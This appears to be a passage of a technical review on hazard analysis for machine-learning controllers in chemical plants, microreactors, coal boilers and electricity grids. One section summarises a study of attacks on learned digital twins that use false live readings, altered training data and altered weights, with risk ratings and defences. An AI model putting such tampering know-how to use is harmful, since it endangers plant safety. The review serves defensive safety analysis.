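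Safety analysis was thus only part of the motive, but it benefits a great deal, as their textbook example of a pump and a valve illustrates. The valve can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. The pump is on or off, and the controller cycles through four steps: open the valve, start the pump, stop the pump, close the valve. That makes 32 combinations, of which the system can reach only 12. The example also lists what a pressure sensor and a flow sensor show in each reachable state, which reduces to this:

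| Valve | Pump off | Pump running |
|---|---|---|
| Working | No pressure, no flow | Pressure and flow |
| Stuck open | No pressure, no flow | Pressure and flow |
| Stuck closed | No pressure, no flow | Pressure, no flow |

The first two rows are identical, so in this cycle the two sensors can never reveal a valve that has stuck open. The system needs another sensor, perhaps a switch on the valve itself. An analyst can find that gap by reading the table before anyone builds the system, whereas with a neural network the analyst would have to think of a stuck-open valve and test for it.

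Engineers can also forbid certain states and use a supervisor program to block any command that would lead to one, such as starting a pump before its seals have enough hydraulic pressure. Software can check that no permitted sequence of commands gets stuck or ends in a forbidden state. Ten valves with four possible states each have about a million combinations, which is too many to review in a meeting but easy for a computer to check.

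The method doesn't identify which states to forbid. Cetiner and Ramuhalli mention opening a valve before starting a pump as a sequence engineers might want to prevent, but the controller in their example opens the valve first. The right order depends on the pump, and determining it takes a HAZOP or an engineer who knows the equipment. A supervisor also can't block faults such as a stuck valve, because it doesn't control when they occur.

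Cetiner and Ramuhalli also put five limits on the autonomous system. It must be classified as a non-safety system, stay separate from the safety systems as the rules require, perform no safety function, not interfere with any safety system, and never override an operator. Once the protection system acts, interlocks lock out the autonomous system until the shutdown is complete. Operators could run the whole reactor without the autonomous system.

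These limits would suit a learned controller just as well and are probably the most transferable part of the study. Their weakness is that they assume the protection system will shut the reactor down if the autonomous system fails to act. The second question in STPA is whether a controller acts when it shouldn't. Such a controller can keep pushing the reactor towards a trip, which raises the demand rate on the protection system even if every trip works. The rule about operators also protects a remote site only while somebody is watching.

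### Attacks on the learned model

A learned controller gives an attacker more to tamper with, since its behaviour depends on training data and stored weights as well as code. In *Cyber Risk Assessment of Traditional and Automated Machine Learning*, Yockey (2023) tried several attacks on a test system. The system connected a simulator of a generic pressurized-water reactor, a large conventional type, to an industrial controller and three learned digital twins. One twin classified the plant's state as normal or abnormal, and the other two monitored a steam generator and forecast its flow. The system had no outside network connection, so the attacker had to be on site.

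Yockey considered three threats: false readings sent to the twins during operation, changes to the database of training data, and changes to a model's saved settings or weights. She rated each attack's likelihood by how complex the attack was and how much inside knowledge it required, and its impact by how much it reduced the model's accuracy. She did this for both a traditional model and AutoML, in which software chooses and tunes the model.

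| Threat, in its likeliest form | Likelihood | Impact on traditional model | Impact on AutoML |
|---|---|---|---|
| False live readings | High | High | Low |
| Altered training data | High | Medium | High |
| Altered weights | Medium | Medium | Medium |

In one test, tampering with a model's settings made half of the training data look anomalous, compared with 1.7 per cent normally. Yockey's remedies include stricter logins, encrypted messages between devices, and monitoring for unexpected changes to the training data. Such monitoring would also catch honest mistakes.

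The difference between the two types of model comes from a single test system and may not hold for other models or plants. A bigger limitation is that impact is measured by lost forecast accuracy, when even a large loss can be harmless if the plant is steady and a small error can matter a great deal at the wrong moment. For MARVEL, Eggers and colleagues worked backward from a cracked coolant boundary to the faults or attacks that could cause it. Yockey's threats would fit into their tables as further deliberate causes, and their method would supply the physical consequences that her matrix lacks.

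As a different defence, Cetiner and Ramuhalli planned to put the state machine on a chip that runs no operating system. They noted that some chips of this type cannot be reprogrammed. With such a chip, nobody could alter the controller over a network. It would suit a learned controller less well, because each retraining would mean replacing the chip.

### From simulation towards hardware

Tunkle and colleagues tested their controllers only in simulation and call for experiments as a later step. Idaho National Laboratory may have come closer to hardware with ACORN, a controller for microreactors cooled by heat pipes, which are sealed tubes in which a fluid evaporates at one end and condenses at the other. The laboratory's *Scalable framework of hybrid modeling with anticipatory control strategy* describes ACORN as a form of model predictive control. It uses three data-driven models, two of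 them neural networks, to predict the reactor's behaviour faster than real time, and then selects commands such as a change in the power profile.

The developers evaluated ACORN at steady power and during load following, with and without failed heat pipes. They used models of a single heat pipe and a 37-pipe system. This is a better failure test than the stuck drum in one respect, because a model with separate pipes can represent heat shifting from a failed pipe to its neighbours. The developers also designed a display to help operators understand the controller's decisions. The laboratory's summary gives no error rates and mentions no hazard analysis.

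ACORN takes its data from "an experimental test bed or simulation", but it isn't clear from the summary whether its commands ever reached physical equipment. If the developers only fed it recorded measurements, the test has the same weakness as the year of past data at Yokkaichi, because the recordings don't change in response to its commands. Having ACORN control an electrically heated test bed would provide much stronger evidence, and without nuclear fuel the developers could safely make a heat pipe fail on purpose. Shannon Eggers, who led the MARVEL analysis, was also an investigator on ACORN, so the laboratory already has someone who could use an STPA to choose those failures.

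## Learned control in power stations and electricity grids

Engineers have installed machine-learning advisory systems in coal-fired power stations and built agents that recommend switching actions on transmission grids, but no hazard analysis of either has been found. Two searches for STPA studies found none that analysed a learned controller on a grid. Neither search covered HAZOP or CHAZOP studies, or looked specifically for power stations or storage, so such studies may well exist.

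### DeepThermal: learning from a boiler's own records

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepThermal*, describe a system they installed at four Chinese power stations to recommend settings for coal-fired boilers. Operators of such a boiler have 70 to 100 main settings to adjust. Mills grind the coal, and fans blow it into the furnace with air through 20 to 48 openings. Valves at these openings have to keep a large fireball in the centre, and the furnace has to stay slightly below atmospheric pressure, or hot gas escapes.

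The researchers used offline reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from recorded data without trying anything on the real plant. They used one to two years of records and left out older ones because the equipment had since worn. The records cover more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls in the general description, but more than 700 sensors and more than 70 controls for Langfang, one of the four stations. The researchers merged similar sensors and similar controls, which left 100 to 170 readings and 30 to 50 actions, and divided the records into steps of 20 to 30 seconds. Merging makes training easier, but a controller that commands a group of air valves as one can't compensate if one of them sticks.

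Zhan and colleagues had no physics-based simulator for DeepThermal, because too much of what happens in a furnace goes unmeasured. They instead trained a neural network on the same records to predict the next readings, the reward and any violations of the limits. Unlike ENEOS, which added simulator data to its operating records, DeepThermal has no independent data that could correct the model if it mistook operators' habits for the effects of their actions.

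The paper also reports a root-mean-square error smaller than the mean absolute error for four of the five prediction models it compares, including DeepThermal's. This is impossible if both errors were calculated on the same data. The figures labelled as root-mean-square errors may be mean squared errors. If so, the root-mean-square error of DeepThermal's simulator is about 0.026 rather than 0.00065, in units that the paper doesn't explain.

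Zhan and colleagues knew the simulator was imperfect and screened its predictions in two ways. They discarded a prediction if small changes to the input altered it a lot. They kept the others, but reduced the reward for those far from the recorded data:

*r*(reduced) = *r* / (1 + *κ*(*l* − *p*))

Here *p* measures how densely the records cover that situation, *l* is the threshold below which the reward is reduced, and *κ* sets the strength of the reduction. With *κ* at 5, the value used in benchmark tests, the reward is halved when *p* is 0.2 below *l*.

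The formula discourages the controller from relying on guesses by lowering the reward for unfamiliar settings, but it does not change the predicted violations. If the simulator wrongly predicts that an unfamiliar setting keeps the furnace pressure within its limit, training gives that setting a lower reward but still treats it as safe.

### Limits, colours and operators

The reward gives a weight of 0.8 to combustion efficiency and 0.2 to cutting nitrogen oxides. Zhan and colleagues treat limits on load, internal pressure, temperature and other variables as costs, which they combine using weights based on experts' opinions. As in other constrained reinforcement learning, training keeps the expected total cost below a threshold.

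When temperature and pressure violations count toward a single permitted total, a controller that never exceeds the temperature limit is allowed more pressure violations, even though avoiding high temperatures does not reduce the harm from those violations. A boiler HAZOP would normally treat the two separately, each with its own consequences and safeguards.

The only published test of how well training enforces a limit uses a benchmark in which a simulated cheetah learns to run with restricted torque at its joints. The method kept total torque below all three limits tested. This is useful evidence about the algorithm, but weak evidence about whether it would keep furnace pressure within limits.

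DeepThermal runs in advisory mode, so operators make the changes themselves. The screen shows the current value of each control above the recommended one. The recommendation turns yellow when the two values are moderately far apart and red when they are far apart. If the boiler leaves the training range and the recommendations become erratic, they will probably turn red, and operators, who are used to red meaning danger, will probably be more inclined to follow them.

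Operators may also enter only some of the recommendations. The controller calculates them as a set, so adding the extra coal without the extra air produces a combination that the controller did not recommend and the operator did not intend. This could easily happen during a busy shift, with dozens of settings on the screen.

Staff type in information that sensors can't supply, such as the chemical properties of the coal. If a new delivery arrives and nobody updates the entry, the controller gives advice for the wrong fuel. This hazard resembles the heavy feed in the illustrative distillation column, and a HAZOP team could find it by applying the guide word "other than" to the coal supply.

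The developers designed DeepThermal to be retrained every few months on new records so that it keeps up with wear. Those records will increasingly show operators following its advice, and the situations it steers them away from will become rarer in the data.

### An hour at steady load

Zhan and colleagues report six trials at two of the stations. In each trial, operators followed the recommendations at a set load, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes.

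| Station | Load | Largest gain in combustion efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 0.52 points |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 0.31 points |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 0.48 points |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 0.65 points |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 0.56 points |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 0.51 points |

These gains would be valuable if they lasted. The researchers estimate that a half-point gain saves a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year. But each figure compares the starting value with the highest value during the trial, and the researchers report no comparable hours without the system. Efficiency fluctuates even without the system, so the maximum will usually exceed the starting value. All six figures show gains, which suggests a real effect, though probably a smaller one than the table shows.

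The trials provide much less evidence about safety. The researchers write that the system ensured safe operation at all four stations and passed acceptance checks by industry experts, but they don't report how often the boilers approached or broke a limit. A steady load is also a much easier test of the system's advice than a sudden change in demand or the loss of a coal mill.

Some of the measured improvements should have their own hazard analysis. At Nanning, the oxygen in the flue gas fell, which means the furnace was heating less surplus air. But with too little surplus air, combustion is incomplete, and carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel can build up and explode. At Langfang, the exhaust gas temperature fell from 136.7 to 128.1°C in one trial. Cooler exhaust wastes less heat, but with some coals it lets sulphuric acid condense and corrode the metal, and a one-hour trial would not reveal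 this corrosion.

DeepThermal has limits and a human check, but its developers have not published lists of losses, unsafe recommendations or loss scenarios. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the limits cover the oxygen level or the acid.

### What makes a grid different

A grid has no safe shutdown equivalent to cutting off a boiler's fuel, because disconnecting every customer is the loss that grid operators most want to prevent.

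Each transmission line has protection relays, which measure its current and voltage and open its circuit breakers when they detect a fault. After a short circuit, this typically takes about a tenth of a second. The relays act separately from dispatch, the control-room work of deciding which generators run and how power should flow. Disconnecting a line protects it, but its power immediately moves to other lines. If those become overloaded, they may disconnect too, and the failure spreads. A relay can therefore endanger neighbouring lines even when it works perfectly, a risk that an interlock on a chemical reactor rarely poses to the reactor next door.

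Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single line, generator or other major component. A small grid that depends on one microreactor can't meet this rule without a backup.

The following example is the author's own. Three lines bring 195 megawatts to a town, and each can carry 100. Because of their electrical properties, line A carries 105 megawatts while B and C carry 45 each. An agent can remove the overload by opening line A, which leaves B and C within their limits at 97.5 each. But if lightning then disconnects B, all 195 megawatts move to C, C also trips, and the town loses power.

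An operator could instead start several small generators in the town, producing 55 megawatts in all. The three lines would then carry a total of 140 megawatts. In the worst case, the loss of line B or C, line A would carry 98 megawatts, which is within its limit.

The hazards therefore include both an overloaded line and a grid that can't survive the next fault. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) lists the N-1 rule alongside limits on temperature and voltage. The central measure in Grid2Op, the simulator that most of these researchers use, is each line's load divided by its limit. That ratio is 1.05 on line A before the switch and 0.975 on lines B and C after it, so an agent rewarded only for keeping the ratio below 1 would learn to make the switch.

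Checking 1,000 possible actions against the N-1 rule on a grid with 1,000 components means calculating the effects of a million outages. A learned model could do this faster, but Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues found in *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems* that models which work well on a normal grid lose significant accuracy when a line is disconnected, which is the kind of case the rule requires operators to check.

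### Hazard analyses of conventional control and storage

*Towards a Systematic Approach for Smart Grid Hazard Analysis and Experiment Specification* (Smith, Piatkowska and colleagues, 2023) analyses a local electricity network with solar panels and conventional controllers. It uses a version of STPA that also covers cyberattacks. The analysis lists five losses, including damaged equipment and interrupted supply, and five hazards, including high, low and oscillating voltage.

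The published extract concerns solar inverters, which can raise the local voltage by injecting reactive power (power that flows back and forth without doing useful work) or lower it by consuming some. When the voltage is already high, injecting reactive power can be hazardous, and so can failing to consume it. If the command comes too late, the voltage may oscillate.

In one scenario, an attacker jams a home's wireless network and delays the measurements that the building's controller needs. The analysts use this scenario to specify a test that varies the length of the delay, the affected building and the number of buildings on the line, and measures the voltage. The same test would work for a learned controller. It is better than a robustness test with arbitrary noise because each disturbance has a stated link to a hazard and a loss.

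*Analyzing system safety in lithium-ion grid energy storage* (Rosewater and Williams, 2015) applies STPA to a grid battery, whose dangers include fire, electric arcs and toxic or explosive gas. Rosewater and Williams present STPA as an alternative to probabilistic risk assessment and do not mention learned control in their summary. The same physical dangers would remain if a learned controller decided when to charge the battery.

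The closest published work to a hazard analysis of learned grid control is *Learning to control in power systems*, which examines four safety problems from AI research in two cases, frequency regulation and local distribution. This helps designers, but an analysis that starts from general AI problems could miss hazards that come from the grid itself. An STPA would start from a blackout or a damaged transformer and work back to the commands that could cause it.

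In Britain, Altabev and Haben (2024) interviewed 25 people from across the energy sector for *AI Risks for Energy Networks* and concluded that nobody had considered AI risks to power systems in detail. They were especially concerned about interactions between algorithms. Suppose 10,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each have separate controllers that wait for cheap electricity. If the price drops and they all switch on together, demand jumps by 70 megawatts. A HAZOP of one charger would not reveal this problem, because each controller does what its owner wants.

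Altabev and Haben favour combining STPA with FMEA, which examines how individual parts fail. That seems sensible, but somebody would have to draw a control structure that includes all the companies involved, and they may not know what the others have installed.

### Agents for switching the network

Operators can relieve a congested line by changing how lines connect inside a substation. If a substation has eight connections and each can go to either of two busbars (the conductors that join them), there are 128 distinct arrangements. Ten such substations have about 10²¹ combined arrangements, which is why researchers have turned to reinforcement learning.

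Most of the agents only advise. The assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) recommends actions in less than three seconds, shows their likely effects and waits for an operator to confirm one. That is fast enough for a line that is slowly overheating, but after a short circuit, relays will have already changed the grid before the operator can respond.

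AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control, is studying three levels of automation: full human control, people and AI learning together, and full AI control. Its grid congestion tool, GridOptions, offers only full human control. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) says that AI support in grid control rooms is still at an early stage and that GridOptions needs better measures of uncertainty, robustness and reliability.

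The project has also released AINETUS, a platform that includes switching agents and a screen for operators. *Enlit World's AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that anyone can now use it. LF Energy, the open-source organisation that hosts AINETUS, lists voltage control among its planned uses, so the hazards that Smith and colleagues found would be a good starting point for analysing the platform.

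According to slides from AI4REALNET (2026), the platform includes an alarm function. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) had earlier described agents that could warn the operator. Like the ENEOS system's announcement that it is in unknown territory, such a warning needs its own analysis. If it comes after the first line has tripped, the operator takes over a grid that may already be failing.

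*AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on the European Commission's research site, CORDIS, states that the project had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios across its three sectors by September 2025. Some tests use simulated attackers and equipment failures to measure how well agents cope and recover. Others cover operators' trust and workload, which most of the chemical studies leave out. But the report describes no losses, unsafe commands or scenarios derived from them. It also credits one agent, trained to imitate good decisions, with "ensuring explainability and safety". That conclusion is too strong, because it is based on the agent outperforming others in a simulator.

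### Blackouts in simulation

In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers tested 12 versions of an agent on a small simulated grid with 14 connection points while an opponent attacked the network. The versions had different rules for returning the grid to its original layout. None completed a run, and on average each kept the grid going for less than 5 per cent of the intended time.

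Judging the agents fairly would also require knowing how long a skilled operator could have kept the grid running, because some attacks may be impossible to survive. In the test, changing the return rule, a natural safeguard, made almost no difference, and survival stayed between 4.6 and 5.0 per cent.

For *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) collected about 40,000 data points from runs in which three agents failed to keep the grid running. They grouped the data into patterns and trained models to predict failures. In 87 per cent of cases, the models correctly predicted whether the grid would survive. That figure does not separate missed blackouts from false alarms, which have very different consequences for an operator. The researchers also identified the regions of the grid that mattered most for predicting failure, which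 an analyst could examine first.

This is the closest thing to a published set of loss scenarios for a learned grid controller. Because it starts from runs that ended in failure, it would leave out an agent that opened line A in the illustration if no lightning struck that day, even though the action was just as dangerous.

### Ranking the risk

Other researchers have graded AI systems by risk without tracing particular accidents. In the 2026 article *AI systems in the energy sector*, Heymann, Huang and colleagues score six systems on seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the system is a black box, acts automatically or could cause harm beyond a local area. They rate fully automated switching of the transmission network the riskiest, with six yes answers.

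The ranking uses an established method that compares every pair of systems. When all seven questions have equal weight, it gives the same order as counting the yes answers, each of which lowers the score by 0.17. Checking the scores against these counts exposes an error in the published table. A demand-forecasting tool with two yes answers has a score of −0.29, but its seven component scores average +0.29. With the sign corrected, it is the second safest of the six systems, ahead of a tool for handling requests to connect new power plants.

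The equal-weight ranking also gives the same score to a tool that judges whether the grid would survive a fault and one that estimates how much electricity Swiss consumers saved. An error in the first could leave operators unaware that the grid is one fault from a blackout. Heymann and colleagues asked six experts to weight the questions, and five gave the most weight to widespread harm, which separates the two tools.

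Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* sorts utilities' uses of AI into four levels of consequence and three of readiness. Such rankings can help a company or regulator decide which systems to analyse first, but they don't identify which commands would be dangerous.

### An unsafe switch

For the agent in the three-line illustration, the missing analysis might begin like this:

| "Open line A" | When it is unsafe | Result |
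|---|---|---|
| Given | The lines carry more than 100 MW in total | Losing B or C overloads the last line |
| Not given | A is overloaded and no other remedy is available | A overheats, sags and may short-circuit |
| Given too late | The total has risen above 200 MW | B and C both overload as soon as A opens |
| Kept in force too long | The total has fallen to between 100 and 142 MW | The town stays one fault from a blackout, although closing A would make it secure |

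The first two rows can both apply at 195 megawatts, so neither opening the line nor leaving it closed is safe. The analyst learns that the agent needs another option, such as starting generators or asking the operator for help. A robustness test could show that the agent fails in this situation, but it could not show that the agent has no safe action available.

Several loss scenarios follow from the same table. The reward may count overloads but not the next fault, or a breaker's status signal may show line B as connected when it is disconnected. A simulator that advances in five-minute steps may calculate the settled power flows after a fault without showing whether the grid survives the first few seconds. Analysts could look for more scenarios with the method of Senczyszyn and colleagues, who disturbed a trained drone controller in simulation to find its unsafe actions.

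The analysis needs a separate scenario for the relays. Engineers set them for the fault currents they expect, which depend on which lines are connected. If an agent chooses an arrangement that the engineers never considered, a relay may trip a healthy line or respond too slowly to a real fault. The agent and the relays would each be working as designed, so the analysis has to cover them together, even though they act separately.

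## Which hazards the published analyses leave out

The published analyses most often leave out hazards that arise from interactions between a learned controller and the plant or people around it. For example, a switching agent and a set of relays can black out a town even though both work as designed. Researchers have given much more attention to faults in the learned model itself.

The table below compares six cases. The entries for Kawasaki and Yokkaichi come from the 2021 summary by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, and the others from the developers' papers (for NAMAC, those of 2020 and 2024). MARVEL's controller is conventional, so some rows don't apply to it.

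"Analysed" means the authors traced the hazard to a cause or a result, tested it, or set a requirement to address it. "Mentioned" means they only named it or did something that bears on it. "Set aside" means they, or the guideline they followed, put it outside the scope. "Not in summary" means the published summary doesn't include it, though the companies may have covered it in the full record. "None found" means we found no mention of it in a research paper, but a brief remark is easy to miss and the developers may have done work they never published. So only "set aside" shows that somebody left the hazard out.

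| Hazard | Kawasaki | Yokkaichi | DeepThermal | NAMAC | Holos-Quad | MARVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions outside the training range | Analysed | Mentioned | Analysed | Analysed | Analysed | Does not apply |
| Simulator error | Not in summary | Mentioned | Analysed | Set aside | Mentioned | Does not apply |
| A reward that omits a safety cost | Not in summary | Not in summary | Mentioned | Set aside | Analysed | Does not apply |
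| Plausible but wrong sensor values | Not in summary | Not in summary | None found | Analysed | Set aside | Analysed |
| Start-up, shutdown and mode changes | Not in summary | Not in summary | None found | None found | None found | Analysed |
| Conflict with other control loops | Not in summary | Not in summary | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Handing control back to operators, and their loss of practice | Not in summary | Not in summary | None found | None found | None found | Mentioned |
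| Retraining and version changes | Not in summary | Not in summary | Mentioned | None found | None found | Does not apply |
| Cyber attack and corrupted data | Set aside | Set aside | None found | None found | None found | Analysed |
| More frequent calls on safety systems | Mentioned | Not in summary | None found | None found | None found | Mentioned |

Some of these entries interpret the sources generously. Yokkaichi is counted as mentioning unfamiliar conditions because the companies wanted stable output "under various conditions", and Kawasaki is counted as mentioning the hazard in the last row because of a goal about alarms, not trips. The Holos-Quad study is counted as analysing an incomplete reward because the researchers trained one controller with a penalty for uneven drum movement and compared it with the others.

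Some gaps in the two Japanese columns are more informative than others. The summary covers each system's purpose, its place among other systems, its learned component and its quality goals. It omits internal quality, which is where plans for retraining belong, so a gap in the retraining row is almost no evidence about what the companies did. A gap about start-up is somewhat stronger evidence, because a company that had set a goal for start-up would have listed it with its other quality goals.

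All five groups with learned systems dealt in some way with unfamiliar conditions, but none mentioned start-up, conflicts with other control loops or handing control back. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, found a similar imbalance in software generally, where most hazard studies of machine learning concentrate on the model and how its developers built it. A general checklist would only partly correct this, so people who know the plant have to identify the remaining hazards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report for all industries, has sections on changing environments, malicious inputs and long-term drift, but its headings don't include start-up, other control loops or the demand rate.

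### Starting up and shutting down

If a continuous plant starts up twice a year and takes two days each time, start-up supplies about 1 per cent of the year's data, so a controller trained on that data learns almost entirely from steady running. ENEOS and Preferred Networks wanted their system to optimize the plant "during normal conditions", but the summary includes no goal for bringing the plant to that state.

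A hazard can arise even when a safeguard works correctly. In the illustrative distillation column, an interlock shuts off the feed and steam because the level is high. The learned controller keeps running, but the steam valve no longer responds to it. Because the column is cooling, the controller keeps signaling for more steam. When the operators clear the fault and reset the interlock twenty minutes later, the valve opens to the commanded position, probably fully open, and the steam heats the cold column much too fast.

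In conventional loops, engineers usually solve this problem by making the loop's output follow the valve's real position while the interlock is active. With a learned controller, the developers must either include the tripped state in training or have the plant switch the controller off. If the plant switches it off, somebody has to decide when to switch it on again. In an STPA, "switch on" would be a control action that is unsafe if it comes too early, for instance when the level is back to normal but the column is still cold.

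The MARVEL reactor's most serious hazard arises after shutdown, when the engines keep cooling it, which is some evidence that hazards outside normal operation matter. Conventional plants provide stronger evidence. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, operators overfilled a tower during start-up while its gauge showed a low and falling level, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people. A learned controller relying only on that gauge would have had no better information than the operators did.

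### Two controllers on one column

At Yokkaichi, as in most plants, the learned controller ran alongside existing conventional ones. The learned and conventional controllers in such plants may all act on the same liquid and vapour.

Suppose the learned controller in the illustrative column responds to a high liquid level at the base mainly by adding steam. The steam boils off more liquid, which rises as vapour and condenses in a drum at the top. A conventional loop keeps the drum's level steady by sending any surplus liquid back down the column. When that liquid reaches the base, the level rises again and the learned controller adds more steam.

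If each extra tonne of steam an hour leads the controller to add another *g* tonnes, the total increase is

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

An initial extra tonne becomes 2.5 tonnes if *g* = 0.6 and 10 tonnes if *g* = 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the increase continues until a valve is fully open or the rising vapour stops the liquid from draining, which floods the column. Both level readings may look steady throughout, because each controller is holding its own level. A new version of the learned controller that reacted more strongly to the level could raise *g* from 0.6 to 0.9 without any change to the drum's loop.

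A HAZOP team could easily miss this if it examines the base and the drum as separate sections. The team would need to ask whether each loop that shares the column opposes or reinforces the learned controller's moves.

The published evidence for this hazard is weaker than for the others and consists mostly of expert opinion. The people Altabev and Haben interviewed about British energy networks worried about interacting algorithms. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *DNV launches new recommended practices for industrial AI*, the classification society DNV wants assurance to capture behaviour that emerges when AI components interact with other components and with people. No plant in the table has reported such a conflict, but a plant could have one and record it only as high steam use.

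### Taking back the valves

ENEOS and Preferred Networks expected that a plant needing fewer people could keep running during an epidemic. That is a benefit while the controller works, but if the controller fails during the epidemic, a small and possibly inexperienced crew has to take over the plant.

The tasks that companies automate can also be the hardest for operators to resume by hand. The job automated at Yokkaichi depended on operators' judgement, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *The impact of AI on industry* (2023). If operators set valves every 15 minutes around the clock, they make about 35,000 adjustments a year, or 7,000 for each of five crews. After automation, a crew that practised manual control for one eight-hour shift every quarter would make 128 a year.

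Suppose the level gauge freezes at its last value on a winter night, four years after automation. The reading stays on target, so the controller leaves the valves alone while the true level falls. An operator eventually notices that the temperature at the base is wrong and correctly stops the controller, but must then set two valves without a working gauge. The most experienced people on the crew last did this regularly four years ago, and the newest have never done it.

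None of the companies in the table has published measurements of how much skill its operators lose through lack of practice. The 2010 rod-control incident at Arkansas Nuclear One shows how quickly a bad handover can have consequences, but it concerned the handover itself and is not evidence about lost skill.

Neither optimizer's summary includes a deadline for warning the operators, but some of the other Japanese records contain timing requirements that would help. Chiyoda and Seibu Oil required their fault detector to give its result before a set time, and JGC timed its corrosion alarm so that staff could prevent a serious incident. A company could set a deadline for an optimizer by measuring how long a crew needs to take over the valves, then requiring the warning at least that long before the level can reach a trip.

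Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC's system grades corrosion in photographs of pipes, and engineers check its results. The companies noted that if engineers stop checking the pipes it grades as sound, the assessment must assume that people have less chance to catch an error. A similar note for Yokkaichi would have made clear that moving from advice to closed-loop control called for a new assessment.

### New versions

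A new version of a controller can make the plant's existing hazard analysis wrong even if it controls the plant better. Suppose version 1 moves the draw-off valve every 15 minutes, and version 2 holds the level steadier by moving it every 30 seconds. The developers see the steadier level and approve version 2. The valve now moves thirty times as often, wears out and sticks shut. The HAZOP already listed "draw-off valve sticks shut" as a cause of high level, but the team had assumed it was rare.

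Hong and colleagues suggest a way to look for such problems. They treat the installation of a new model as a control action and apply STPA's questions to it. Developers can create a hazard by installing an upgrade too early, without enough analysis, or by leaving an old model in place too long. In one loss scenario, developers trust a new version's improvements without checking how it works with the systems around it. Hong and colleagues also found that their first monitoring plan did nothing to ensure that anyone kept looking at the screen after too many notifications. Their example is an app that recommends walking trails, so it demonstrates the method but provides no evidence about plants. Both scenarios are still easy to apply to plants.

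Frequent updates also weaken the evidence from past operation. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband, an engineer at Siemens's railway business, and Schäbe, a safety assessor at TÜV Rheinland, consider whether a record of successful use could replace analysis of a learned model. Even for the lowest safety integrity level (SIL 1), they cite a requirement of 3 million hours without failure, or about 342 years for a single plant. If developers replace the controller every year, each version can run for at most 8,760 hours at one plant, or 0.3 per cent of the requirement. Several identical plants could pool their hours, but only if they ran the same version in similar conditions.

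DNV's recommended practices call for assurance at least as often as the system changes. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes gives an example requirement that developers define in advance how often they will update a component, or what will trigger an update, and how they will judge the test of a new version. Setting the test criteria in advance keeps developers from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results.

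### More calls on the interlock

An optimizer can make accidents more frequent without sending a command that looks wrong. Suppose a reactor's interlock acts 20°C above the target temperature. Upsets that raise the temperature that far happen once in ten years, and the interlock fails once in 100 demands, which gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year. An optimizer then raises the target by 5°C because the reactor makes more product when it is hotter. An upset now needs to raise the temperature only 15°C above the target to reach the interlock's limit, and upsets of that size happen three times in ten years. With the same interlock, the accident rate triples to 0.003 a year.

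| Situation | Demands a year | Interlock fails | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the optimizer | 0.1 | Once in 100 demands | 0.001 |
| Target 5°C nearer the limit | 0.3 | Once in 100 demands | 0.003 |
| The same target, with a better interlock | 0.3 | Once in 300 demands | 0.001 |
| The same target, but two-thirds of the upsets no longer happen | 0.1 | Once in 100 demands | 0.001 |

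The third row would be expensive, because an interlock that fails only once in 300 demands must meet SIL 2. Supporters of learned control expect the reduction in upsets shown in the last row, and it is possible, since a steadier plant should have fewer upsets. But the controller must remove two upsets in three just to keep the risk unchanged, and it may mainly remove the small daily disturbances that are common in training data. The upsets that reach a trip often start with a failed pump or a stuck valve, which better tuning does not prevent.

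Even when the interlock works, each demand on it trips the plant, which loses production and has to start up again. The optimizer therefore triples these restarts too. One plant owner told the Liaison Council's interviewers that an interruption caused by defective AI would mean a huge loss.

The offshore tank collapse that Crawley describes comes closest to an accident of this type, but the staff there had replaced the normal control with a protective device, whereas an optimizer running near a limit only triggers the interlock more often.

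Trips are too rare to settle the question quickly. At 0.3 demands a year, a plant has a 30 per cent chance of running for four years without one, compared with 67 per cent at 0.1. Engineers could instead count how often the temperature rises 10°C above the old target, which should happen often enough to compare the years before and after the optimizer. Measuring from the new target would hide the change.

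### If the controller may do anything

A plant engineer could object that most rows in the table are unnecessary. A HAZOP team assumes that the valve may go fully open or shut for any reason and asks whether the plant can withstand it, without listing the bugs in a conventional controller. Braband and Schäbe write that a hazard analysis considers the control system "as a black box anyway", so it does not matter whether the box contains a learned model.

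The argument for analysing the valves instead of the network is strong, because a team can list every position of two valves but not every way a network might go wrong. Even a long study of the network might find 50 faults and miss the most important one. If the plant is safe for every valve position and every movement between them, it is safe whether a bad command came from an unfamiliar feed, a poor simulator, a badly chosen reward or an attacker who altered the network's weights. The analysis also still holds after retraining, because it never relied on the old version's behaviour.

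The Liaison Council accepts that owners may not need risk-avoidance goals for a learned component that only tracks equipment wear, if an independent safety system detects the equipment's failure. Yokogawa's record for a system that assesses worn catalysts contains no such goals.

The argument works for some hazards of the illustrative column. Suppose the level can fall by at most 5 centimetres a minute, whatever the controller does with its valves. An interlock with its own gauge, of a different type, takes 10 seconds to close the draw-off and steam valves once the level reaches 1.8 metres. The level then stops at about 1.79 metres, safely above the 1.7 metres at which the tubes begin to dry out. The engineer can work this out from the size of the valves and the speed of the interlock, without knowing anything about the network.

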